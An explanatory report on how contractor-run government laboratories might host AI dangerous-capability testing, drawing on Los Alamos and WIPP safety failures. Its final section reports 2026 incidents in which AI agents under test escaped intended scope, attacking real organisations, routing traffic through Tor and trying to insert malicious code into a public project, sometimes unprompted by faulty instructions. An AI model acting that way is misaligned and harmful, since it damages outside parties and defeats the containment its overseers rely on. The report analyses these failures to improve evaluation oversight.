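# Safety culture and accountability when contractors operate public AI evaluation facilities

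## How contractors run public laboratories, and what an AI evaluation facility does

A government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory is a research site that the state owns and an outside organisation runs under contract, using its own employees. The United States has run most of its national laboratories this way since the 1940s. A government could use the same arrangement to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided. It would pay for the testing facility and hire a nonprofit, a university or a company to run it. The contractor can provide expertise that a civil service struggles to recruit, but officials must answer to the public for hazardous work that they don't carry out themselves.

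Such a facility involves three parties. The sponsor is the government body that owns or pays for the facility and signs the contract. The operator is the outside organisation that runs the facility and employs its staff. The developer is the company whose AI model the staff test. A national laboratory has a sponsor and an operator, but usually no equivalent of the developer, whose product is being tested and whose sales depend on the result.

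### The contract and the money

The arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. The Department of Energy and its predecessors have relied ever since on firms and universities for the skills to run their sites, according to *Performance Evaluations Could Better Assess Management and Operating Contractor Costs* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. The department had 22 of these contracts in fiscal year 2016 and spent almost $193 billion on them over the eleven years ending that year. They cover laboratories, weapons plants, a nuclear waste repository and the country's emergency oil stockpile.

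Contractors run public laboratories under a management and operating contract, a long-term agreement to operate a research, production or testing site that the government owns or controls and that mainly serves one of the agency's major programmes. *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the rulebook for federal purchasing), defines the contract in roughly these terms, and the older wording in *17.601 Definition* (2026) differs little. Virtually all agencies have adopted the rewrite as a working text. However, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the council in charge of the rulebook proposed the formal version of this part only on 18 September 2026 and set no date for a final rule.

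Some of the limits in the rewritten text matter for AI testing. Only the Department of Energy and agencies with the necessary statutory authority may sign such a contract, and department officials told GAO that no other agency uses one. Another department would need an existing statute that allows it to sign one, or a new one from Congress. An operator also may not exercise regulatory powers on the government's behalf or set basic policy. It could conclude that a model gives real help to somebody making a pathogen, but only officials could order that model kept off the market, and only if the law gave them that power.

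Within those limits, the operator does nearly everything. It employs the scientists and runs security, buildings, grounds and internal audit. Such support work accounted for between a quarter and a half of operators' costs in fiscal year 2015. The operator must keep the laboratory's work substantially separate from its other business. The parties must also provide for an orderly handover of people and work if the operator changes, so that staff can keep their jobs under a new employer.

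Laboratory contracts normally work by cost reimbursement, which means the sponsor pays the operator's allowable costs whether or not the operator completes the work. Operators draw this money directly from federal accounts instead of sending invoices in the ordinary way. Under a fixed-price contract, a supplier promises a specified piece of work for a set sum and loses money if the work runs over. Under cost reimbursement, the government generally carries the risk of an overrun, as GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) reiterates. Sponsors accept this risk because nobody can price research in advance. The same is true of AI evaluation, where a sponsor cannot know in January how many models will arrive by December or what they will be able to do.

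An operator that recovers only its costs has no financial reason to do the job well, so the sponsor usually adds a fee. The award fee is a payment above costs whose size depends on the sponsor's yearly rating of the operator. GAO set out how the cycle runs:

1. The sponsor writes a plan that states what it expects and how it will judge performance.
2. At the end of the period a board of officials evaluates the operator against the plan, on a scale that runs from Excellent to Unsatisfactory.
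3. A single official decides the sum. A rating of Excellent releases 91 to 100 percent of the available fee, and Very Good releases 76 to 90 percent.

Much of this rating depends on judgement. For goals the sponsor can measure, such as a delivery date or a cost target, it may use an incentive fee instead. All the contracts GAO analysed also let the department take back part of a fee the operator had otherwise earned if the operator's performance fell below minimum requirements for safety, health or the environment. Some also let an operator with high ratings earn extra years on the contract, which may be worth more to it than the fee.

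A second term, federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), refers to a kind of institution that a university, a nonprofit or a self-contained unit of a company runs under a long-term agreement with a US agency, with limits on outside work. Under the Department of Energy's *Part 35* (2025), the department's copy of the rewritten rules on research contracts, an FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term research need that neither the government's own resources nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. It gets special access to government staff, facilities and data, including suppliers' confidential data, and in return must accept duties of independence. Each agreement lasts at most five years, but the sponsor may renew it. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are FFRDCs and also run under management and operating contracts. But an FFRDC can work from its own offices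 under another type of contract, so an agency without the authority to sign a management and operating contract can still sponsor one.

### Self-checking and safety culture

A sponsor with a few dozen officials on a site cannot watch thousands of contractor employees. The Energy Department's answer is the contractor assurance system, meaning the operator's own system for finding, reporting and correcting its problems, on which the sponsor's oversight partly relies. The department's Order 226.1B, as GAO described it, has six required elements. The operator must

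- have a way to validate that the system itself works,
- assess its own activities, above all those where a mistake would have grave consequences,
- log each problem and grade it by risk,
- tell the sponsor's contracting officer in good time,
- feed the lessons back into the planning of work,
- and track its performance against targets and against comparable organisations.

Officials then adjust how often and how thoroughly they inspect based on how well they think the system works. This saves effort, but if an operator has a poor system and a good reputation, both its own staff and the sponsor's will miss problems.

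The order does not bind every laboratory. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, which lists the directives in the Illinois particle physics laboratory's contract, shows that the parties removed the order in August 2025. In the same month, the department's nuclear energy office adopted its own *Policy for Federal Oversight and Contractor Assurance Systems* (2025), which keeps the order's central idea that federal overseers should use information from the operator's system wherever appropriate.

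Paper systems depend on people being willing to record bad news, and safety culture affects whether they are. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, and later found that it was widely used but not clearly defined. The group first defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". The definition covers both the framework that managers set up and the way staff respond to it.

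The US laboratories now use a similar definition. The Department of Energy's *DOE Safety Culture* defines the term as an organisation's values and behaviours, "modeled by its leaders and internalized by its members", that make safe work the overriding priority. The *Safety Culture Policy Statement* from the NRC, which regulates US civilian nuclear plants, makes the conflict more explicit by describing leaders and individuals committed to "safety over competing goals". In everyday words, safety culture is the shared values and habits that decide whether people in an organisation put safety first when it competes with other goals, such as a deadline or a fee.

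The IAEA group recognized that safety culture could seem too vague to check, and it expected managers everywhere to respond with "But this is what we do already". It treated attitudes as invisible and looked for their visible effects in who reports to whom, whether safety staff have enough time and money, and what happens to a person who stops a job. A sponsor of an AI facility can look for the same things.

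### From receiving a model to issuing a finding

Public bodies already use government staff to test AI models. The main one in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026; Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October. CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year and, as of November, had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has a budget about eight times as large and tests the most advanced models with its own staff. CAISSI's parent, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also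 runs a blind-testing programme through its Information Technology Laboratory. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, developers and researchers volunteer models, and NIST runs them on data that it keeps private. The first three tasks, open since August 2026, have models analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks test performance, which is much narrower than searching for dangerous capabilities.

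An evaluation for dangerous capabilities typically goes through these stages.

1. The facility and the developer agree on access. The testers may get the same connection over the internet that a customer has, or a special version of the model without its training to refuse harmful requests, or the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model itself. More access allows better tests and leaves the facility with more to lose.
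2. Staff turn a worry into a question that a test can answer. "Is it dangerous?" becomes "Can a person with two years of biology and this model plan the following procedure without a critical error?" Careful testers also write down beforehand which result would alarm them.
3. Engineers build a sandbox, a computing environment with no route to outside systems beyond what the test needs. Many tests let the model work as an agent that writes and runs code for hours, so the walls matter.
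4. Staff run the tests: sets of expert questions, mock networks for the model to attack, trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. They also try to draw out the model's best performance with better instructions, extra tools or further training. Testers call this elicitation. Without it, a low score may only mean that they gave up early.
5. Staff score the results and read the transcripts, looking for anything that spoils the measurement. A tool may have been broken. The model may have seen the answers during its training, the problem that NIST's locked data addresses, or it may have behaved differently because it recognised a test.
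6. The facility issues its risk finding, a stated conclusion about what the model can do or is disposed to do, with its uncertainty. Before that, a careful facility arranges a back-check, in which someone independent of the first tester repeats a sample of the tests.

The calculations here use an invented facility that costs $60 million a year, six times CAISI's allocation and about three quarters of AISI's budget. Its operator completes 40 model evaluations a year, at an average of $1.5 million each. The available fee is $1.2 million, or 2 percent of the budget. On the federal scale above, an operator rated Very Good would earn between $912,000 and $1.08 million.

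### Safe testing and reliable findings

The operator of the example facility can fail its sponsor in two ways. First, it can cause harm while testing. For example, an agent could escape the sandbox and attack a real company's network, a thief could copy the weights of an unreleased model, or working instructions for a pathogen, which staff produced in order to score them, could end up on somebody's laptop. Second, it can test without incident but report a risk wrongly, either understating it because elicitation was weak or overstating it because the model had memorised the test.

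Running a facility safely does not ensure accurate evaluations, or the reverse, and the two goals sometimes conflict. A sandbox so tight that the model cannot use its normal tools is very safe, but it makes the model look less capable than it is. Strong elicitation measures capability more accurately, but it means deliberately making a dangerous system temporarily more dangerous.

The national laboratories' record is directly relevant to harm during testing. Their staff handle hazardous material on a public site for a contractor that recovers its costs, is rated each year and supplies much of the information behind that rating. At a contractor-run AI evaluation facility, staff would handle model weights instead of plutonium, but the people involved would have the same relationships and the same reasons to hurry or keep quiet. Lapses would probably be harder to notice than the laboratories'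 experience suggests, because radiation sets off a detector, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place.

The safety record of contractor-run laboratories bears on wrong findings only by analogy. A mistaken report injures nobody in the building. If one in twenty of the example facility's findings were wrong, a sponsor who read all 40 reports in a year might be unable to pick out the two mistaken ones. Accident statistics from a weapons laboratory cannot show whether a biology test measures what it should, or how testers respond to pressure when a developer with billions at stake disputes a draft. They do give some evidence of whether employees report unwelcome facts, which is also necessary for sound findings.

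The analogy has some support in the nuclear literature. The IAEA group applied safety culture to the people who run a plant and to the designers, manufacturers and researchers who supply it. It held that the suppliers' primary responsibility is the quality of their product, and gave "a safety report" as one example of a product. An AI evaluation facility is in both positions, because it handles the hazard and writes the report that others will rely on. A sponsor can draw on eighty years of laboratory history for handling the hazard, but for the report it has to rely mostly on the much shorter record of AI testing.

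## What went wrong at the national laboratories

Three stoppages show how contractor-run laboratories fail. Two of them, in 2004 and 2013, were at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The third came after a drum packed by Los Alamos staff released radiation at a waste repository in the same state in February 2014. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, sponsored the laboratory. The University of California operated it in 2004 and by 2013 shared the job with the engineering company Bechtel and others.

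### The 2004 shutdown

Los Alamos National Laboratory had plenty of warning about its safety problems. From July 2003 to June 2004 it recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents, up from 81 in fiscal year 2002, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). In August 2003 plutonium contaminated two employees during a routine inventory. The laboratory stopped some work at its plutonium facility but had not finished correcting the causes eleven months later. In March 2004 a mobile crane struck an overhead power line and nearly killed several workers.

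The laboratory was also losing track of classified computer disks. The Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work* covered an earlier episode, in late 2003, when the university halted some computer operations because ten disks were missing. Staff may have destroyed them without logging it.

Managers knew that the trouble went beyond individual mistakes. In 2001 a task force had told them that employees saw the safety, security and environmental rules as an obstacle to their science. The sponsor also knew this. The new head of NNSA's site office, who arrived in April 2004, thought the safety culture was much less rigorous than at the department's other sites. He and the laboratory discussed a series of smaller stoppages, one facility at a time, but had agreed on nothing by July.

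On 7 July staff reported two classified disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing the required eye protection. Laboratory officials told GAO that employees in both cases had disregarded procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. On 16 July, after consulting the university and NNSA, the director, Peter Nanos, stopped all work except activities designated critical.

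The missing disks had never existed. Staff had entered inventory numbers for disks that were never made, and the employees responsible later falsified records to hide the error. Meanwhile, the deputy energy secretary had ordered every departmental site with similar media to stop using them and count them, at a reported cost of $13.2 million outside Los Alamos. In a later memo quoted by The Spokesman-Review, he called the accounting trouble a symptom of "a much broader disease of failure to follow procedures". This seems fair, because an inventory that lists nonexistent disks can also omit real ones, and an outside sponsor cannot tell from the inventory which error has occurred.

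The laboratory and the site office then sorted 384 activities by hazard. They cleared all 341 low-risk activities to resume by 18 August, but the last of the dangerous work did not return to normal until 27 May 2005, more than ten months after the shutdown began. Some of the most hazardous work never stopped, including explosive tests for urgent weapons programmes, which went ahead under exemptions and special NNSA oversight. Staff reviews found 430 problems that needed fixing before work could restart and another 3,047 that could wait.

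Nobody knows what the shutdown cost. The laboratory estimated $121 million and NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million, but GAO judged neither total accurate. GAO illustrated the difference between the two methods with a hypothetical unit whose staff cost $10,000 a day and spend 40 percent of their time on low-risk work. Once the low-risk work resumed, the shutdown cost $6,000 a day under the laboratory's formula, while NNSA's method still put it at $10,000 a day until all of the unit's work had resumed. Two weeks into the shutdown, the site office told the laboratory to track the costs, but the laboratory estimated staff time by formula and did not create separate accounting codes until January 2005.

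The example facility would face the same problem on a smaller scale. If all its work stopped for ten months, the sponsor might still pay up to $50 million in costs while about 33 evaluations were delayed. Without accounting codes for a stoppage, which cost little to set up in advance, the sponsor cannot tell what it paid for.

NNSA reimbursed almost all the costs of the shutdown, though it gave notice that it intended to refuse $14.3 million. It also cut the university's fee for the year to $2.9 million out of a possible $8.7 million, the largest reduction ever imposed on a national laboratory according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Imposes Major Fee Penalty in Response to Los Alamos Safety* (2005). NNSA had at first questioned whether the operator had the authority to order a shutdown, but later accepted that running a laboratory prudently can include stopping it.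 An operator that is unsure whether its sponsor will pay for a shutdown has a reason to delay one.

The behaviour that prompted the shutdown continued after it. In March 2005 several employees took off their protective equipment in a contaminated area and were exposed to airborne radioactive material. In June two others inhaled fumes while mixing acids. One went to hospital but did not tell management for seven weeks.

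### The 2013 pause at the plutonium facility

Nobody was hurt in the events that led to the 2013 pause. They concerned criticality safety, which means preventing an accidental nuclear chain reaction. If workers put too much plutonium too close together, the reaction can start without warning and give everyone nearby a lethal dose of radiation. Laboratories prevent this largely by limiting how much material may sit in one place and how close together the pieces may be, so safety depends on people following written procedures exactly.

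The programme drew several warnings that spring. The Criticality Safety Support Group, an expert panel, assessed it in March, and staff from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the energy secretary, followed in May. According to trade-press coverage reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a local watchdog, workers had mistakenly switched two containers, which put a vault area over its mass limit, and inspectors found nuclear material stored in a workstation against the rules. The laboratory paused work in one room so that staff could walk through each operation and check that they understood the limits.

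NNSA's field office had recently asked the laboratory how it planned to address the March and May findings, according to *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 21, 2013*, written for the Safety Board (Davis and Verhaagen, 2013). The laboratory had sent an action plan and was still checking how far the problems extended. On 27 June its director, Charles McMillan, paused all programme work at the facility. *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending July 5, 2013* noted that staff could still move material when necessary to leave it in a safe and stable state (Davis and Verhaagen, 2013). AI testers would need a similar exception, since abruptly stopping an agent halfway through a test may leave credentials live or destroy the logs needed to work out what it did.

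The laboratory's federal sponsor and its safety overseer described the pause differently. In July, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2013) wrote of "significant non-compliances" with departmental requirements and industry standards. It added that some of the deficiencies were long-standing and pointed to flaws in both federal oversight and the contractor assurance system. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2013) replied in August that the pause was a precaution based on concerns it shared with the laboratory. Later evidence favours the Safety Board's account. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Review of the Plutonium Facility Restart of Fissile Material Operations* (2016), by the department's independent assessment office, also described the weaknesses behind the pause as significant.

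The laboratory restarted procedures one at a time, after managers had reviewed each and documented the result. About two-thirds of the work had resumed after a year, according to Los Alamos Study Group's *A Year After Pausing Plutonium Operations, Two-Thirds of Los Alamos PF-4* (2014). The last operations had still not restarted in June 2016, three years after the pause began. The lost capacity mattered because this was the only US facility able to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. A sponsor with only one laboratory for an essential task cannot send the work elsewhere while it fixes the laboratory, which weakens any threat to close it.

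It is harder to say how much worse conditions had become by 2013. The facility logged 15 criticality infractions in the first half of that year, about twice the rate of 2011, which had 16 in total, and 2012, which had 15. The increase may partly reflect closer inspection rather than worse behaviour, because two outside teams were examining the programme in those months. The 2011 and 2012 totals are arguably more troubling, since the laboratory kept the facility running while it averaged more than one infraction a month for two years.

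### The 2014 release at the waste plant

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant buries drums of radioactive waste from weapons work in a salt bed deep under the New Mexico desert. Late on 14 February 2014, a drum packed at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which a different company ran, burst underground. Los Alamos staff had filled it with nitrate salts and used a wheat-based cat litter to soak up the liquid. Nitrates feed combustion and wheat burns, so the mixture slowly heated until it broke the drum open. The mineral litter used before would have been safe.

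The change of litter came from a change of procedure. *Nuclear Contractor's Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, described the procedural change as an unauthorised alteration to how the laboratory handled this waste, and as one of the reasons the operator lost most of its fee that year. Staff at the plant received a sealed drum with paperwork that described it as fit for burial, and they had no practical way to see what was inside.

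Some of the contaminated air then bypassed the plant's filters and escaped outside through an exhaust duct. NucNet's *WIPP report says radioactive release was preventable* traced this partly to a 2008 reclassification that removed the ventilation system from the list of equipment needed to protect workers from a radiological accident. The operator, the department's headquarters, its local field office and outside organisations all missed chances to catch this mistake. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (2019), the first investigation concluded that poor ventilation design, made worse by decaying safety programmes and safety culture, led to the release and to a slow, ineffective response.

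The U.S. Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015) reported that the release caused low levels of internal contamination in 21 people and left traces of plutonium and americium off the site. Other accounts put the number of people at 22. NucNet wrote that 21 people "initially" tested positive, so one late test result probably explains the difference. The extra case does not change how serious the exposure was.

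Estimates of the repair bill differ much more because they cover different things. The department's 2014 recovery plan allowed about $240 million to get the plant working again, not counting a new permanent ventilation system. Press estimates two years later reached $2 billion because they included the ventilation system and the cost of keeping the repository open for extra years to make up for lost time. The plant buried no waste for almost three years, until January 2017. The lower figure is reasonable for the first repairs, but a sponsor estimating the public cost of such an accident should start closer to the higher one.

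Together, the investigators' reports of April 2014 and April 2015 make it hard to blame any one organization. The Los Alamos operator made the dangerous drum, the plant's operator ran the inadequate ventilation, and the department oversaw both operators. An AI evaluation facility will often rely on other organizations' work, such as a model prepared by the developer or a sandbox from a software supplier, and its staff will be tempted to accept the descriptions that come with it without checking them.

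### GAO's review of almost 100 reports

GAO's *Nuclear and Worker Safety* (2007) helps show whether these three cases were bad luck, because it looked for recurring causes across the department's three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore in California and Sandia, based mainly in New Mexico. GAO's auditors collected almost 100 reports issued since 2000, including accident investigations, inspections by the department and NNSA, and Safety Board reviews. They listed the factors blamed in each report, sorted them with a tool they designed with GAO's methodologist, and discussed the resulting categories with several of the bodies whose reports they had used. They also visited all three laboratories and checked incident databases and enforcement records.

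The reports covered nearly 60 accidents or near misses serious enough for a formal investigation, none of them fatal. Fifteen happened after the shutdowns at Los Alamos in 2004 and at Livermore's plutonium facility in 2005. The Livermore facility took 16 months to return to full operation. GAO grouped the causes under three headings.

- **Lax attitudes to safety procedures.** Experienced staff trusted their own knowledge over the written rules, and managers did not insist. In one case at Los Alamos, two employees received electric shocks from a winch over four days and kept working. They reported the shocks only when the winch broke down.
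- **Failure to find and fix problems.** In 2000 a sealed plutonium-handling cabinet at Los Alamos leaked and exposed workers in one of the ten worst intake accidents in 41 years of departmental records. A similar release two years earlier had involved the same cabinet and some of the same people.
- **Weak oversight by NNSA's site offices.** Each office had only about 100 staff, and too few of them had the right technical knowledge. At both Livermore and Los Alamos, critical senior nuclear safety posts stood empty for more than a year.

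Some earlier accidents closely resembled the drum rupture. In 2002 researchers at Los Alamos switched an experiment from 4 percent chlorine gas to pure chlorine after only an informal evaluation. The apparatus exploded seconds after they fled the room. In 2005 laboratory staff shipped a package without testing it for contamination because they assumed the recipient would take precautions. He assumed it was clean and carried radioactive material to his home and to relatives in Kansas and Colorado. Nobody detected the contamination for 11 days.

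NNSA broadly accepted GAO's report but argued that safety had been impressive given the number of employees, the years covered and the danger of the work. It pointed to falling injury rates and called its own oversight excellent. GAO replied that people sometimes fail to report injuries, and that injury rates are not a useful measure of nuclear safety, where one accident can harm the public. It also cited a December 2005 Safety Board report, which found that injury rates had fallen at NNSA's sites but the number of serious accidents had not.

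GAO's reply is convincing on what injury rates can measure, but its method has a weakness. Investigators write reports after something has gone wrong, and when they look for lax attitudes, unlearned lessons and thin supervision, they nearly always find them. GAO did not apply the same categories to comparable private sites or to laboratory units with clean records. Its three causes describe well how these accidents happened, but they are weaker evidence that the laboratories had these problems more than other workplaces did.

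### Whether the laboratories were worse than other workplaces

During the 2004 shutdown, Brad Holian, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for 32 years, tried to answer this question in *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (Holian, 2004). He compared recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 person-years from 1993 to 2003. The US chemical industry had about half the rate of manufacturing as a whole, and DuPont, a chemical company famous for its safety record, had about half the rate of the chemical industry. From 2000 onward, Los Alamos had a lower rate than DuPont, so its rate was below roughly a quarter of the manufacturing average.

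The laboratory's head of safety was not reassured by the fall in its injury rate. In *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership*, McAtee (2005) agreed that the rate had dropped steeply, from 6.0 in 1996 to 1.5 in 2001, but said that the improvement had since reversed. In July 2004 the rate was 1.9, against an average of 1.7 for the department's 27 research contractors. ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, reported less favorable figures from McAtee in *Los Alamos safety record*: 2.5 for Los Alamos, 1.5 for Brookhaven and 1.2 for Lawrence Berkeley. It added that Los Alamos counted its subcontractors' injuries, which made its record look worse than it was. The laboratory's exact rank among its peers means little because the rates depend so much on which months and workers are included, but those choices can't account for its large advantage over ordinary industry.

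The rate also rose during the shutdown, when most of the dangerous work had stopped. A letter in Physics Today's *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab’s Safety, Morale, and Leadership* gave it as 2.0 for the first half of 2004 and 2.5 for the first nine months. If working hours stayed level, the rate from July to September must have been about 3.5. Distracted people may have hurt themselves more, or people may have started reporting cuts and sprains they would once have ignored, after a director had threatened to fire anyone who flouted the rules. The rate can't show which explanation is right, which is a good reason not to pay an operator for lowering it. NNSA officials themselves worried in 2007 that rewarding fewer accidents would lead to fewer reports.

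The laboratories probably had fewer everyday injuries, such as falls and cuts, than most factories. But a low injury rate is a poor measure of how safely they handled plutonium. Similarly, an AI facility with no injured employees may still have lost a set of model weights.

There is no good evidence that sites run directly by the government are safer. Contractors run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, so the department has almost nothing to compare them with. Government employees have also had serious accidents. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention potentially exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax after one of its laboratories sent out samples it had failed to inactivate. In 2021 NIST, CAISSI's parent, damaged fuel in its own research reactor in Maryland. These examples were selected in the same way as the Los Alamos cases, so they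 cannot settle which arrangement is safer, but they do show that employing everyone directly would not eliminate serious accidents.

Famous failures, such as the 1997 tritium controversy at Brookhaven and the 2012 break-in at the Y-12 weapons plant, are a selective record because they leave out the uneventful years at every other site. Los Alamos also attracts unusual attention. Holian pointed out that Sandia and a departmental office in Albuquerque had lost track of similar classified media within the previous year, and nobody had accused them of a cowboy culture. The Safety Board kept full-time representatives at Los Alamos and Livermore, so it would see more of what happened there.

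Hindsight also distorts the record, because warnings precede almost every accident but often appear when no accident follows. A sponsor therefore cannot use the record to calculate the odds of a disaster in a given year, or to conclude that contracting out caused these ones. The record does show that operators and sponsors sometimes knew about a specific hazard for months or years and left it in place, despite contracts, inspections and assurance systems designed to prevent that. More than one management team had such problems. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2022) described improvements under the operator that took over in 2018, but also injuries and a flood in a nuclear facility, which NNSA took as signs that the laboratory had not fully learned from earlier errors.

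### Recurring failure patterns

The evidence is strongest for problems left unresolved and for unreviewed changes, where investigators could point to a specific cabinet or procedure. It is weaker for production pressure, which people rarely write down. The clearest record of that pressure is a recovery plan written after the 2004 shutdown, which required Los Alamos to make twelve months' worth of plutonium pits in ten months.

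| Pattern | At the laboratories | Warning sign at an AI evaluation facility |
|---|---|---|
| Known problems left open | The same cabinet leaked plutonium twice in two years; corrections from August 2003 were unfinished in July 2004 | The same sandbox flaw turns up in two incident reports, or fixes pass their deadline with nobody responsible |
| Changed procedures not reviewed | Pure chlorine replaced a 4 percent mixture; wheat litter replaced mineral litter | Staff give a model a new tool or network connection without a fresh security check |
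| Production put before safety | Employees saw safety rules as an obstacle to science; managers squeezed the schedule after a shutdown | Staff skip transcript reviews or back-checks to meet a developer's release date |
| Sponsor reliant on the operator's word | A false inventory triggered searches across the department; officials missed the error in the ventilation's classification | Officials read the operator's summaries but never open the logs or watch a test |

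## What has already gone wrong in AI evaluation facilities

In July and August 2026, AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that AI models had acted against outsiders' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. These cases are more relevant to sponsors than the laboratories' accidents. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI had tested models without some of the safeguards used in the public versions, which is a normal part of elicitation. AISI's own staff ran its tests, while one private contractor ran tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI also had a separate failure on its own research network.

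### AISI's open connection

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which AISI was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to break into). In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The response was quick, but the activity had started three days earlier, on a Saturday. The alert came from general monitoring that picked up an unusual route out of the network. If the agent had used an ordinary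 connection, AISI might have found out much later.

AISI's account of the causes is mostly about its own decisions.

- Staff had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to restrict this one.
- Nobody had built monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran.
- In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside the permitted scope. The instructions also did not say what agents were forbidden to do on the internet.
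- AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

The last cause probably matters most, because it helps explain why AISI had not dealt with the first two. At Los Alamos, staff changed how they packed a waste drum without proper review, whereas AISI kept its procedure the same as the models became more dangerous, so no procedural change prompted a review. There had also been a public warning when OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July, four days before AISI's evaluation began.

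The faulty instructions only partly explain the agents' behavior. AISI found that agents went out of bounds in some runs even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. It found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. For example, a volunteer who maintained the software project refused the malicious code. A sponsor should therefore not count the lack of harm as evidence that AISI's containment worked.

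AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. It reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. It said it could resume most of its work.

### One contractor, three developers

The contractor in the other cases was Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv. It had raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery, and its clients included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular built the simulated networks and ran the environments, so it is the closest existing equivalent to the operator of a shared testing facility.

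Anthropic found the problem by searching its old records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 past runs. The review turned up three incidents, in six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. The models' instructions had told them that they had no internet access, but the connection was open. Events then moved quickly:

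1. On Thursday 23 July Anthropic began the review and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It had identified the three incidents by the next day.
2. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.
3. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved in a similar incident.
4. Anthropic published its account on 30 July and OpenAI followed on 4 August. Meta confirmed its case on 5 August.

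In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first count had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. The July search had relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for an upcoming investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Preparing for the outside investigation therefore exposed the gap before the investigation began. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

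Neither company was clearly responsible for the open connection. Irregular configured the environment, and Anthropic supplied the instruction that said there was no internet access. Anthropic attributed the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the companies and said that neither had known the connection was open. Either could have found it by trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking the internet paths before testing and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

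In April, Anthropic had started a company-wide effort to strengthen its security and had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and in these cases a contractor managed that configuration.

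It had also generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Sampling is a weak check for incidents this rare. A random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had a 47 percent chance of including at least one of the six bad ones, and reviewers would still have had to notice what was wrong.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the contractor's account. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations for a new model. In one scenario, its engineers gave an imaginary company a name that matched a real web domain, and their background check missed the match. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Irregular also argues that ordinary monitoring tools work poorly on logs from hacking tests, because nearly everything a model does in these tests looks like an attack.

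That argument is partly convincing for tests that need internet access, but much less so for a test that is supposed to be sealed. In a sealed test, any traffic to an outside address is a fault, whatever the model intended, so a simple rule could have blocked or flagged it without having to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

Irregular said that the public disclosures all stemmed from a single evaluation scenario and were not materially separate incidents. This is consistent with OpenAI (2026), which reported that its model had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. But it does not fit all of Anthropic's cases, because Anthropic wrote that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The badly chosen name explains why several models attacked the same company, but the more general fault was the open internet connection.

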